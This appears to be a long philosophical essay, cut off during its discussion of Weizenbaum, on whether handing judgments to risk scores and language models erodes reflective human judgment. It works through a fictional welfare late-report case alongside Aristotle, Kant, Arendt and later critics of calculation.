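# Delegating Judgment to Automated Systems and the Loss of Reflective Human Judgment

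## What it means to hand a judgment to a machine

Delegating a judgment to an automated system means letting software decide, or largely decide, a question that a person used to decide by considering the case. Lenders do this with credit scores, schools with essay-grading programs, and government offices with software that works out who qualifies for a benefit. The simpler forms are decades old, but language models have recently extended the practice to reading a file and writing a reasoned answer.

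Much of the debate about automated systems concerns their errors and biases, but an older, more philosophical strand concerns the people who stop judging. Thinkers from Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century to the political theorist Hannah Arendt, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith have held that judging differs from calculating. Several of them feared that people who hand over judgment lose something that a correct answer does not replace. Judgment here means deciding how to see and treat a particular case when no rule settles the matter by itself. Calculation means deriving an output from inputs by a fixed procedure, whether a person wrote the procedure or a computer learned it from data.

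### A late report

The people in this welfare office case are fictional, but the rule comes from the US regulations on Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with little money who are old, blind or disabled. Recipients must report new earnings, and the agency can deduct a penalty from the benefit of anyone who reports late without good cause. Under the Social Security Administration's *No penalty deduction if you have good cause for failure to report* (1994), a recipient has good cause if she was "without fault" or if her failure to report was not willful, meaning that she did not fully know of the obligation or did not fail "intentionally, knowingly, and purposely". The official must consider any physical, mental, educational or linguistic limitations she has. She may have to repay the overpayment even if she has good cause, so the official's decision affects only the penalty.

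The claimant took a cleaning job in March and reported the wages seven weeks late. She reads little English, and her brother, who normally deals with her letters, was in hospital for most of that time. She says she mentioned the job to a clerk at the front counter when she came in about a change of address, and thought that was enough. The file shows that two years earlier she reported a different job on time and on the right form.

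### Four ways to decide it

A caseworker who decides alone has to interpret the facts himself. The earlier report suggests that the claimant knew about the obligation, but her brother may have filled in that form, in which case it shows very little about her. The caseworker can telephone and ask. He also has to decide whether telling a clerk at the counter is a poor excuse for not reporting or a sort of report, which would make the office partly at fault. The regulation does not settle this. *Seven Elements of Phronesis* (Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues, 2023), a paper on practical wisdom and automated decisions, lists questions that guide people in such situations, including: "Is this reasonable? Are the categories right?" Kant distinguished fitting a case under a concept one already has from searching for a concept that fits the case, and the caseworker does some of each. None of this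 makes him reliable, since a colleague might impose the penalty on the same facts, and so might he on a bad day.

Now suppose the agency puts a fixed rule into software. Someone in the policy branch has to turn "willful" into conditions a computer can check, and decides that a report more than thirty days late brings a penalty unless the record shows that the claimant was in hospital, lost a close relative or suffered a natural disaster. The computer checks each file against these conditions in the same way every time. In this case, the person in hospital was the claimant's brother. The form has no field for his hospital stay or for conversations at the counter, so the claimant is penalized.

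In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan explain that an institution that automates a rule has to fix every criterion in advance, so the system can't consider a detail that nobody anticipated. They give the example of a system for allotting care to sick people, which had a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. The regulation on late reports covers *any* limitation of the kinds it names, but a form can list only some of them.

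Under the fixed rule, the caseworker only types in the facts. People still judge, but they do it earlier, and about kinds of claimants rather than this one. The policy staff judged when they chose the three excuses. A programmer may have judged too. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that programmers may fill the gaps in a vague policy themselves and so end up making policy.

Not every rule in software takes over a judgment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes from the federal rules systems that only automate calculations or apply a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. Applying that criterion didn't require judgment even when people did it without computers, unlike deciding whether someone has good cause.

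To build a statistical risk score, by contrast, an analyst collects several thousand old files and turns each into a row of numbers, such as days late, previous late reports and hours worked. The analyst also picks a target, the one fact about each file that the score should predict. A program then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, converts the sum into a probability, and adjusts the weights until these probabilities match the target as closely as possible across the old files. More elaborate models replace the weighted sum with a more complicated calculation, but they learn from past cases in the same general way. The finished weights give a new claimant a score between 0 and 1, say 0.71.

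What 0.71 means depends on the target the analyst chooses. The regulation is about willfulness, but no column in the old files records whether a claimant was willful, so the analyst has to use something else. If the target is what past caseworkers decided, 0.71 means that about 71 in 100 claimants with similar numbers got a penalty. If the target is something that happened later, such as another late report within a year, it means that about 71 in 100 similar claimants were late again.

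Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish between automation that follows hand-written rules, copies past human decisions, or predicts an outcome, but they warn that predicting a seemingly objective target often still relies on human judgment. When there is no objective ground truth, someone has to judge what counts as an instance of the target. Using a stand-in for the target can also cause serious errors. In one example they discuss, developers of an algorithm for choosing patients for extra care used healthcare costs as the target. The algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, because they cost the system less than equally ill patients who were not Black.

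The caseworker has a score as well as the file. The score doesn't account for the brother's illness because no column records it, and the caseworker may not realise this. He still has to decide whether to accept the excuse and how much weight to give the score.

A language model does not need the case sorted into columns. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of text to predict which piece of text comes next, then train it further on tasks for which people or other programs grade its answers. The agency gives it the whole file as text, including the claimant's letter in her own language, along with the regulation and an instruction to draft a decision. The model generates the draft piece by piece, each piece depending on everything before it. The draft might mention her difficulty with English, treat the conversation at the counter as evidence that she was not hiding the job, address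 the earlier report, and conclude that she had good cause. The complaint that fixed rules have no room for unforeseen details therefore mostly does not apply to a good language model, at least for details that somebody wrote down. Philosophers disagree about whether a model that does this is judging.

In 2026 Nevada's unemployment agency was preparing to work in roughly this way. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google-run tool that goes through the material from an appeal hearing and produces a ruling for a referee to approve. The caseworker in the example would be in the referee's position. He can sign the draft, change it or throw it out, so he formally has all the power he had when he worked alone. But he now starts from an answer with reasons attached, and the reasons will read smoothly whether or not they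 are good.

### Prediction, recommendation and decision

A prediction is a claim about what is or will be true, and a recommendation proposes what to do about it. A decision puts an action into effect. Once the office imposes the penalty, the claimant's legal position has changed and somebody has to answer for the change. The risk score is a prediction, the language model's draft is a recommendation, and the fixed rule's output is a decision if the office lets the rule run unattended.

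Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a view about what matters. Suppose 0.71 really were the probability that the claimant was willful. If the agency regards penalising a blameless claimant as exactly as bad as excusing a willful one, it should recommend a penalty whenever the probability is above 0.5, as it is here. If it regards the wrongful penalty as three times as bad, the expected harm of penalising her is 3 × 0.29 = 0.87 and the expected harm of excusing her is 1 × 0.71 = 0.71, so it should excuse her. The cut-off has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, though the prediction is unchanged. Data on late reports cannot determine how much worse one error is than the other. Someone has to choose that ratio, and an official who sets a cut-off because it seems about right has chosen it without noticing.

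Turning a recommendation into a decision takes authority, which an institution can keep with its officials or give to the software. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers both possibilities, since it defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Under the Government of Canada guide, a decision is partly automated even if the system only gives the officer a score or a summary of the file. This broad definition is sensible because a summary that omits the brother can harm the claimant's case as much as a recommendation to penalise her.

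Koutsikouri and colleagues describe a range of systems, from those that communicate a finished decision to those whose recommendations the user can ignore. But users who can ignore a recommendation may never do so. In an office where each caseworker has forty files a day, recommendations may in practice become decisions without anyone changing the rules.

### Displacement, surrender and erosion

People who say that delegation makes us lose our judgment may have different losses in mind. One is displacement, in which people have fewer occasions to judge because a system decides for them. The fixed rule displaces the caseworker almost entirely. He is not accepting its output uncritically, because nobody asks him to accept it. His ability to judge may well improve if the agency moves him to appeals, where he hears hard cases all day. To show displacement, an observer can count the cases in which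 a person considered the merits before the outcome took effect, and compare the counts from before and after the agency introduced the software. The count should include the policy branch and the appeals office, because some of the judging may have moved there from the front desk.

Surrender happens when a person who could judge adopts a system's output with little or no scrutiny. The term comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which defines "cognitive surrender" as ceasing to construct an answer and taking over an external system's instead. The paper distinguishes this from offloading, in which a person deliberately gives a discrete task to a tool such as a calculator. A caseworker who has software add up a claimant's wages is offloading, but he surrenders if he signs the system's draft on good cause after reading only the last line. He still sees every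 file, so he has as many occasions to judge as before, and he might decide the cases as well as ever if the system broke down.

A caseworker's agreement with the system is weak evidence that he has surrendered his judgment, because a careful caseworker also agrees with drafts that are right. His response to wrong drafts is more informative. *From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of people making decisions with AI advice, measures overreliance as the fraction of cases with wrong AI advice in which the person's decision matched the AI's. If 20 of 200 drafts are wrong and the caseworker signs 15 of those 20, his overreliance is 75 percent.

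Even this figure needs care, because he might have made six of the 15 mistakes without any draft. A fair test therefore also needs people who work unaided. Shaw and Nave included such a group, and secretly varied whether the AI's answers were right. A caseworker who studies a wrong draft closely and finds it convincing has made an error, but he has not surrendered his judgment. Only something like a record of which documents he opened, and for how long, would distinguish his error from surrender.

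Erosion is a decline in the ability to judge unaided, through lack of use. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this de-skilling and observes that each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, while the accumulation wears the skill away. The paper puts the decline down to repeated automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Lack of practice alone would seem to be enough. Imagine a caseworker who checks every draft against the file and corrects the bad ones. He still decides every case, and he scrutinises. But he never again takes up a raw file and works out for himself what the issue is, and after five years he may be poor at it. (One could call this displacement from one part of the job. The boundary is not perfectly sharp.)

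Evidence of erosion has to come from people working without the system. Ideally, a researcher would test the same caseworkers unaided before they start using the drafts and again some years later, and compare them with similar caseworkers who never had the drafts. Shaw and Nave cite research of this general kind on doctors performing endoscopies, who became worse at unaided diagnosis after repeatedly deferring to AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows learners through years of practice in which they could delegate to AI, then measures their performance without it. A trainee who always had the drafts may never have acquired the skill, so a learner's poor unaided performance doesn't necessarily show erosion. The result for the welfare office is much the same, because in time nobody there can decide a late report without the system.

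### If the output is right

Suppose the language model's draft correctly finds that the claimant had good cause, on grounds that an experienced caseworker would endorse, and the caseworker signs it after forty seconds. The claimant is not penalized, and no count of errors would show that the caseworker handed over his judgment. What, if anything, has been lost when the output is right?

Perhaps nothing is lost when a machine decides claims instead of a caseworker. A claims office exists to decide claims correctly, a correct decision in forty seconds is better than the same decision in an hour, and the caseworker's mental exercise is not the claimant's concern. This is a serious argument, and anyone who rejects it has to identify a loss that occurs even when the machine decides correctly.

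*Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023) gives the example of an adult playing chess with a child. The adult brings patience and empathy to the game, thinks back over earlier games, and may pick a move because it opens up a kind of play the child has not met. If the adult delegates the task of finding a strong move, they get a strong move without the patience, empathy and reflection. The caseworker may also have been doing more than producing outcomes. While puzzling over this file, he might have noticed that the front counter has no procedure for people who report a job in conversation. The loss may instead fall on the claimant. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that a decision can be good for reasons other than accuracy, such as that the people it affects can understand and contest it.

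Whether a draft ruling on good cause is right can be checked only against somebody's considered view of the case, whereas a prediction that a claimant will report late again can eventually be checked against what she does. Nevada's contract required a 90 percent success rate, and The Nevada Independent reports that a ruling counted as a success if state workers deemed it correct. The assurance that the output is right therefore depends on people who can still judge such cases and who take the trouble to do so. Erosion would take away that ability and surrender would take away that effort, but the office might go on reporting the same success rate.

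## Judgment as applying a rule and as finding one

The caseworker with the late report had a regulation to apply and still had to judge. Aristotle's explanation is that general rules give the wrong answer in some cases, while Kant's is that even a faultless rule requires judgment from the person who applies it.

### Aristotle on particulars and exceptions

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle describes practical wisdom (*phronesis*) as a reasoned capacity to act well with regard to what is good or bad for human beings. It has to include knowledge of particulars, because people always act in a particular situation. For example, someone who knows that light meats are easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will not make anybody healthy, while someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do better.

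Aristotle thinks that at some point reasoning ends and a person simply has to see the case for what it is, much as one sees that a figure is a triangle. Seeing cases well takes experience, which is why, he says, some young people are good at mathematics but none have practical wisdom.

Unlike later writers, Aristotle doesn't oppose judgment to calculation. In W. D. Ross's translation he says that "to deliberate and to calculate are the same thing". But by calculating he means working out what to do, which needn't involve a fixed procedure.

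Aristotle's account of equity, in Book 5 of the same work, explains why laws need correcting. Laws have to be general, but on some subjects no general statement is correct. So lawmakers settle for what holds in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blames neither them nor the law, since the error comes from the subject matter. When the general wording is wrong for a case, the right course is "to say what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". He calls this correction equity, and compares it to the lead ruler used by builders on the island of Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

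Aristotle points out in the *Rhetoric* that lawmakers who want to punish wounding with a weapon can't list every kind and size of weapon, because a lifetime would be too short. They use broad words, so a man who hits someone while wearing a ring is guilty under the law's wording, though he is really innocent. For Aristotle, judging equitably means considering what the lawmaker meant, what the accused intended, and the whole story.

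The software rule for late reports had an exception for claimants in hospital but none for a claimant whose brother was in hospital. An official who practises equity would ask what the policy staff would have written if they had thought of someone who relies on a relative to read her letters. Here the answer is fairly easy, because the hospital exception is obviously meant for people who couldn't deal with their post. The question is harder when the wording was a compromise between lawmakers who disagreed, since there may be no answer they would all have given. An official can also pass off his own preference as theirs.

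Könczöl (2024) argues that Aristotle's equity, which most readers take to be a way of softening the law, can also favor a stricter reading. Suppose a claimant knows that the software imposes a penalty only after thirty days, and deliberately holds every report until day 29. The rule doesn't penalize her. There are good reasons not to punish people beyond the words of a law, but the general rule fails in her case as much as it does when it is too harsh.

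The agency could add an exception for each such case, and after some years a rule with forty exceptions might go wrong very rarely. Aristotle's argument does not rule this out. But before anyone can add an exception, someone has to notice that the existing rule gave the wrong result, and the rule does not help them notice.

### Kant's regress

Kant's argument applies even to a rule that needs no exceptions. It comes at the start of *The Analytic of Principles*, a part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant defines judgment there as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule, and argues that logic can't supply rules for doing this. Step by step, the argument runs:

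1. To apply a rule to a case, a person has to determine whether the case falls under the rule, and this takes judgment.
2. Suppose that a second rule told the person how to determine it.
3. The second rule is also a rule, so by step 1 it takes judgment to apply it.
4. A third rule for applying the second would take judgment in turn, and so would a fourth, without end.
5. People do apply rules, and nobody works through an endless series of them first.
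6. So at some point a person applies a rule without a further rule for applying it.

Kant leaves step 5 unstated, but his argument needs it. He concludes that judgment is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught".

Suppose the welfare agency issues a memo on the word "willful", under which officials must presume that a claimant knew of her obligation if she had sent in the form before. Then someone asks about forms that a relative filled in, and the agency issues a second memo making an exception for forms "completed by another person". In the claimant's case, her brother wrote the answers and she signed, so it is unclear whether another person completed the form. A third memo could settle that, but officials would have to interpret its words too.

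Each memo in the series helps, and each may leave a smaller question open than the last. The argument is only that memos can't remove the need for judgment entirely. This applies to easy files too, because an official who finds a case obvious has still seen for himself that it falls under the rule.

Kant writes that a physician, a judge or a ruler may know the rules of the profession well enough to teach them and still make mistakes in applying them. He thinks some lack a natural talent for judgment, while others have had too little training through examples and practice. He calls examples the "go-cart" of judgment, after the wheeled frame in which infants learned to walk. He also thinks examples do some harm, since they rarely match a rule exactly and tempt people to treat the rule as a formula.

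Kant adds in a harsh footnote that a lack of judgment is what people ordinarily call stupidity, and that there is no remedy for it. This is hard to reconcile with the remark about training. Perhaps he meant that practice develops the talent only in people who already have some of it. The regress argument doesn't settle the question, because it shows that no set of rules amounts to judgment but doesn't explain where judgment comes from.

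A more serious difficulty arises a few pages later, where Kant explains how a concept applies to things we perceive. The concept "dog", he writes, signifies a rule by which the imagination can sketch a four-footed animal in general, without limiting itself to any particular dog. He calls such a rule a schema. But if recognising a dog takes a rule, the regress threatens to start again, since we would have to apply the schema too.

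The best solution is probably to treat a schema as a procedure the mind carries out rather than an instruction it consults. A cook consulting a recipe has to work out what "a pinch" means, while an experienced cook just takes one. Kant says little about how the procedure works, and calls it "an art concealed in the depths of the human soul". The difference between consulting a rule and carrying one out becomes important when a computer applies the rule.

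### When there is no rule to apply

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, judgment always starts from a given rule or concept. Kant added a second form in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He defines judging there as thinking of a particular "as contained under the universal", in the modern translation quoted by Hannah Ginsborg, where the universal is a rule, principle or law. Judgment is determining when we already have the universal, and reflective when we have only the particular and must find a universal for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, determining judgment is the same activity Kant described in the earlier book, and reflective judgment is the more distinctive part of the later one.

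A court makes a determining judgment when it decides whether a man who rode off on his neighbor's bicycle stole it. The court has the concept of theft and must decide whether this act falls under it. The man may admit that he took the bicycle but deny that he stole it, because he meant to bring it back. Aristotle noted in the *Rhetoric* that defendants often admit the act but dispute the name for it. A gardener also makes a determining judgment when she checks a spotted tomato leaf to see whether the plant has blight.

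The 1961 trial in Jerusalem of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, can serve as a legal example of reflective judgment. According to the philosopher David Luban in *Arendt After Jerusalem*, Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial, regarded the Holocaust as an unprecedented crime, an attack on the very status of being human. If she was right, a lawyer who classifies it as murder on a large scale is using a concept that doesn't fit and has to look for a better one.

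People also have to find concepts in everyday situations. A woman notices that an old friend has been short with her since his promotion. She considers coldness, then envy, but neither explains why he is friendly when they meet away from the office. He now manages the people the two of them used to make fun of, and she eventually thinks of embarrassment, a concept nobody had given her to check him against.

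Kant was thinking mainly of beauty and the study of nature. A naturalist facing a great variety of plants and animals has to assume that they fall into species and genera that people can grasp, and that a few principles cover many cases. Observation can't establish this assumption in advance, because the search for order already relies on it. Kant says that reflective judgment has to give itself the assumption as a principle, because if it took the principle from outside, it would be determining judgment.

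Kant's definition of reflective judgment doesn't quite fit the caseworker, because he always has a regulation. He comes close to reflective judgment when he wonders whether "late report" is the right description of a claimant who told a clerk in good time. People who apply Kant to law and politics commonly, and usefully, extend the term to questions like this. But the regress argument doesn't depend on that extension, because it is about cases like the bicycle, in which everyone agrees on which concept to apply.

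### What Arendt took from Kant

Arendt planned a book on judging, but when she died in 1975 she had written only the title page, with two epigraphs. Her readers therefore have to work from essays and lecture notes, above all Arendt (1982), *Lectures on Kant's Political Philosophy*. She took Kant's theory of beauty as her model for judging.

Arendt's reasons were political. She wrote in 1953 that totalitarian government had exposed the "ruin of our categories of thought and standards of judgment", a phrase quoted in *A Capacity for Agreement*. Luban adds a moral reason. Arendt had seen respectable Germans with firm principles exchange them for Nazi ones, while the people who refused had often doubted all along that such principles were objectively valid. She wanted to know how someone could judge well without a reliable rule to follow.

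Kant raises a similar puzzle about beauty. In *The Critique of Judgement*, he observes that a person who calls a flower beautiful expects everyone to agree, as though beauty were a fact about the flower, while a person who merely likes its smell does not. Yet nobody can prove that the flower is beautiful. If a listener doesn't find a poem beautiful, showing him that it obeys all the critics' rules or that a hundred other people admire it won't convince him.

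Luban illustrates the point with chocolate and chamber music. Nearly everyone likes chocolate, but nobody thinks that those who don't are making a mistake. Chamber music bores most people, but those who love it are convinced that the others are missing something. So some claims, it seems, can be right or wrong even though no one can prove them and many people dispute them. Arendt thought that moral and political judgments were like this. One can only woo other people's agreement by drawing their attention to what they have overlooked.

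On Kant's account, a *sensus communis*, or common sense, keeps such a claim from being a mere preference. By this he means a capacity to weigh one's own judgment against those other people might make, not ordinary shrewdness. Doing so guards against mistaking a private quirk for a feature of the thing being judged. His three maxims are to think for oneself, to think from the standpoint of everyone else, and to think consistently. Kant calls following the second maxim enlarged thought, and Arendt calls it enlarged mentality. A judgment made in this way is valid to the extent that others could come to share it if they also considered other people's standpoints.

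The caseworker might consider how a penalty would look to the claimant, to the clerk who perhaps nodded and wrote nothing down, and to another claimant who struggled with the form but submitted it on time. He imagines their views without polling them, and he need not agree with any of them.

How the caseworker should go about this depends on how Arendt is read. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Enlarged Thought in Arendt and Kant* (2016) argues that she changed Kant's idea of a general standpoint so that it involves visiting the specific situations of specific people. On this reading, the caseworker should picture himself unable to read his own post. The Center's *The Courage of Judgment* (2013) plays down the visiting and makes the figure of an impartial judge in a tribunal central. On that reading, he should put aside both his sympathy and his irritation.

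Either exercise can obviously go wrong. For example, a man who has never needed anyone to read him a letter may imagine that need badly. Kant wanted judges of beauty to consider the judgments others could possibly make more than the ones they actually make. That seems poor advice for a welfare official, who can telephone people and ask what they think.

Kant also insists that the judgment be one's own. It can't rest on "a collection of votes", and he calls it heteronomy, or being governed from outside, when other people's judgments determine one's own. A risk score that an analyst has trained on past decisions is very nearly a collection of votes. Kant would let the caseworker doubt his own view because of the score. He accepts that on questions of fact, what many people have observed can count as proof. So past decisions may be weak evidence about whether this claimant knew the rule, but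 they can't show whether telling a clerk *ought* to count as reporting.

*Re-thinking Judgment and Opinion as Political Speech in Hannah Arendt's Political Thought* sets out how Arendt's readers disagree about whose judgment she was describing. Ronald Beiner, who edited the lectures, asks whether judging belongs to the active life or is a solitary activity of the mind. Passerin d'Entrèves finds two models in Arendt, an actor who judges in order to act and a spectator who judges in order to draw meaning from the past. Lederman replies that Arendt only ever described the spectator. The essay proposes that a judgment is both a reflection on other people's standpoints and something one then says to them in public.

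The caseworker is an actor who must decide this week, so if Lederman is right, Arendt's account fits a historian of the welfare office better than it fits him. Luban makes a related complaint that Arendt cared about moral judgment only in emergencies and assumed that custom settled everyday questions. He considers this a blunder, because people regularly face small dilemmas of loyalty, secrecy and tact that no custom settles. That seems right, and the late report is a similarly small dilemma. Arendt's description of judging can still hold, since enlarged mentality does not require an emergency.

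### Does a machine escape the regress?

A computer that runs the thirty-day rule compares the number in one field with 30 and moves to the next instruction. It doesn't interpret the rule, and it needs no second rule about how to apply the first. This looks like a counterexample to step 1 of Kant's argument, because the computer has applied a rule without any act of judgment.

But the computer applies a substitute for the rule in the regulation. The regulation is about people and whether they acted willfully, while the program is about entries in a file. Suppose a claimant spent a night on a trolley in an emergency department, and the form asks whether she was in hospital. A clerk has to decide what to enter before the computer can start. So step 1 still holds for rules about people and events, and Kant's argument correctly predicts that an office with hand-written rules in software will still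 need judgment wherever someone turns facts into entries.

The computer does reveal a gap in Kant's argument, though. Kant shows that the chain of rules must end in something other than consulting a further rule, but he assumes that this is a human talent. A mechanism that simply carries out a procedure would end the chain equally well, provided it could take its input from the world instead of from a clerk's entries.

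A learned system comes much closer to doing that. Engineers can train a program to recognise dogs using photographs labelled "dog" or "cat", much as the analyst trained the risk score on old files. The program takes in the color of each pixel, so no clerk enters features such as "four legs" or "wet nose". No one has written a rule about dogs either. The computer follows exact instructions for multiplying and adding, but it executes them without interpreting them, and they don't mention dogs. The trained program looks a good deal like Kant's schema on the reading suggested above, a procedure that something carries out without consulting it.

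The regress argument therefore has little force against learned systems. It shows that judging can't consist entirely in consulting rules, but a calculation can run without anyone or anything consulting a rule, so the argument doesn't show that judging differs from calculation. That stronger conclusion requires a further premise, such as Smith's view that judging requires a commitment to the world that one's representations are about.

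There is a case that such a system exercises reflective judgment, because it starts from particulars and arrives at a general pattern that nobody gave it. Examples train it, as they train Kant's physician. Some programs even work without labels. A clustering program can sort ten thousand welfare files into groups with similar features, and one group might consist of people whose reports were late because a relative dealt with their letters. The agency may have had no name for such people before.

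The opposing case is strong for the risk score. Before training began, the analyst fixed the labels, "penalty" and "no penalty", and the objective of matching them. Training could not reveal that "late report" is the wrong category for a conversation at the counter. If past caseworkers used a bad category, a better training procedure would reproduce it more faithfully. In Kant's terms, the universal was given from the start, and the program found a way to sort cases under it. This is determining judgment, or an imitation of it, learned from examples instead of a written rule.

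Clustering does not use fixed labels, but it still has a fixed objective. The analyst chooses which features to record and how to measure similarity, and often sets the number of groups too. Kant would say that the principle came from outside. This is less damaging than it sounds, since people also get their sense of what resembles what from their biology and upbringing, not by choice. But they can come to distrust it, as the woman did when she gave up on envy, while a standard clustering program has no step for reconsidering its measure of similarity.

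Arendt's account of judgment doesn't settle the question. She holds that judgments come from neither deduction nor induction, and learning from thousands of files looks like induction. But she calls this her "main assumption" in treating judgment as a separate capacity, so it can't be used to refute someone who thinks that people's judgments are themselves the product of a great deal of unnoticed induction.

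Arendt's notion of exemplary validity is more useful here. "Courage is like Achilles", she told her students, meaning that one person can show what courage is without a definition. No single file has that role in the risk score, because each one only slightly changes the weights. But an official can put one well-decided case into a language model's instructions and ask it to treat the new claimant in the same spirit, and the draft may follow the example in ways the official never spelled out.

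Language models also weaken the complaint about fixed categories. Their developers fix the training objectives, but that doesn't necessarily limit the finished model to sorting cases under headings someone gave it. Given the claimant's file, it may well write that telling the clerk was itself a report, and that the office has no procedure for recording one, as a reflective caseworker would have written. It is hard to tell from that sentence alone whether the model reflected or recombined what reflective people have written. A better test would use cases that fit none of the familiar categories, and check whether the model objects to the categories unprompted, and only when they don't fit.

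Even a model that passed could be used in an office that accepts only "good cause" or "no good cause" as an answer. No one would then see its remark about the counter unless the caseworker read more than the last line.

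## Calculation, and the fear that it replaces judgment

Kant's regress argument leaves open whether judging is a kind of calculation. Thomas Hobbes, writing more than a century before Kant, thought all reasoning was calculation. In *Leviathan* (1651) he calls reason "nothing but reckoning", by which he means adding and subtracting names that people have agreed on. (Smith later gave "reckoning" a narrower sense.) Hobbes gives an example in *De Corpore* (1655). A man sees something far off and can tell only that it is a body. When it comes closer he sees that it is alive, and when it speaks he concludes that it is rational. He adds the three ideas and gets the idea of a human being.

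Hobbes applied this to law as well, writing that lawyers add laws to facts to determine what is right and wrong in people's actions. On this view, the caseworker with the late report adds the regulation to the file. If he gets the wrong answer, he has added incorrectly or started from a bad definition, and a machine that added more reliably would make a better caseworker.

Hobbes also saw that able and careful people get different answers. Since nobody's reason is certain to be right, he says, people in a dispute have to accept an arbitrator's verdict or come to blows. But people who disagree about a sum can usually find the mistake by checking it again, while two caseworkers who disagree about whether telling a clerk was a "report" can keep rereading the file and still disagree, because they are arguing about what to call it. Hobbes would want a stricter definition of "report". That often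 works, but Kant's regress is a reason to doubt that it always could.

### Calculating without numbers

The twentieth-century critics of calculation accepted that people calculate much of the time, but feared that people would come to do nothing else. These critics had different ideas of what calculation is, although their complaints are easy to mistake for a single one.

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger gave his version of this fear in his 1955 *Memorial Address*, which contrasts calculative with meditative thinking. People think calculatively when they take conditions as given and work out how to use them for a purpose they already have. This counts as calculation, he says, even if it "neither works with numbers nor uses an adding machine or computer". By this standard, a hotelier who decides on a hunch to repaint the lobby before the summer is calculating.

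Meditative thinking is reflection on the meaning of what is going on, and Heidegger demonstrates it. He starts from the composer's birthday, wonders whether art has to grow out of a native soil, asks whether people still have one, and arrives at the atomic age. Scientists were asking how to control atomic energy, but Heidegger asks what happens to people who come to see nature as "a gigantic gasoline station", a question he thinks would remain even if no bomb ever went off. He says that both kinds of thinking are necessary and does not want anyone to give up machines, but he fears that people will come to accept calculative thinking as the only kind.

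Heidegger's speech is little help to someone with a case to decide. He compares meditative thinking to a farmer waiting for seed to ripen but doesn't explain how it would lead to a verdict. Meditative thinking also doesn't seem to protect anyone's judgment, since Heidegger had as much practice in it as anyone and still joined the Nazi party in 1933.

Max Horkheimer, who led the Frankfurt School of German social theorists, makes a related complaint in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947). He distinguishes two kinds of reason. People use subjective reason to work out the probable results of different means and pick the means that suits a given end. Objective reason is for judging whether the end itself is reasonable. Horkheimer thinks modern people increasingly believe only in subjective reason, so the claim that justice is better than oppression sounds as empty to them as the claim that red is prettier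 than blue.

If a wrongful penalty is three times as bad as a wrongful excuse, officials in the welfare office need only subjective reason to work out that the cut-off should be 0.75. Horkheimer would worry that they come to treat the figure of three as a matter of taste, or as something for a manager to set, and no longer know how to argue about it. He offers less guidance on how they should argue. He did not believe that anyone could simply go back to the older metaphysics that had once supplied the ends.

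Horkheimer and his colleague Theodor Adorno partly blamed markets for the change. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, cites their argument that a society built on exchange makes unlike things comparable by turning them into quantities, and that people eventually regard anything that can't be reduced to a number as an illusion.

For both Heidegger and Horkheimer, then, someone who uses no numbers may still be calculating. And an analyst who runs a regression to find out whether penalties do any good, and who is ready to argue for abolishing them, is not doing what Horkheimer deplored, though her software is calculating in the ordinary sense.

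### The planners in Vietnam

Arendt wrote in "Lying in Politics" (1971) that the planners of American policy in Vietnam "did not judge; they calculated". Newspapers had published the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of that policy, that year, and Arendt wanted to know how intelligent men had produced such a disaster. Many of the planners came from universities and think tanks and prided themselves on being rational. They looked for laws that would make political events as predictable as physical ones, and they put percentages on risks and returns. In a 1965 memo, one planner divided the American aims into 70 percent avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 percent keeping territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent giving the South Vietnamese a better life.

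Arendt uses "calculation" to mean applying formulas to human affairs, which have no laws to put into them. People can always start something new, so events could always turn out differently, and a planner who trusts a formula stops looking at what is happening. The planners did not need a computer to calculate in this sense, and Arendt says only that it was as if one "had been let loose in Southeast Asia". Horkheimer might have objected instead that they took their ends for granted.

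An obvious reply is that the planners calculated badly. In 1964 the CIA advised that the fall of South Vietnam would probably not bring down its neighbors one after another, but the planners kept assuming it would. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made the reply in general terms after Weizenbaum took up Arendt's argument. McCarthy (1976) wrote in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* that when someone puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, we should criticize the assumptions, not rationality or logic.

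McCarthy seems to be right about the CIA's advice, and Arendt herself stresses that the planners ignored it. But no intelligence report could have shown that avoiding humiliation deserved 70 percent rather than 40, and writing down a number made a questionable ranking of aims look like a finding.

### What ELIZA taught Weizenbaum

In *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976), Weizenbaum quoted Arendt on the planners. He was a programmer and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his programming gave him a more exact idea of calculation than the philosophers had. To him it meant following rules that fix every step and leave nothing to interpretation. If the rules of a game were that complete, he wrote, no two referees could ever disagree, and "judgment" would be the wrong word for what they did. He called it "a determined calculation" (quoted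 in Berry's *Judging Computation*, 2024).

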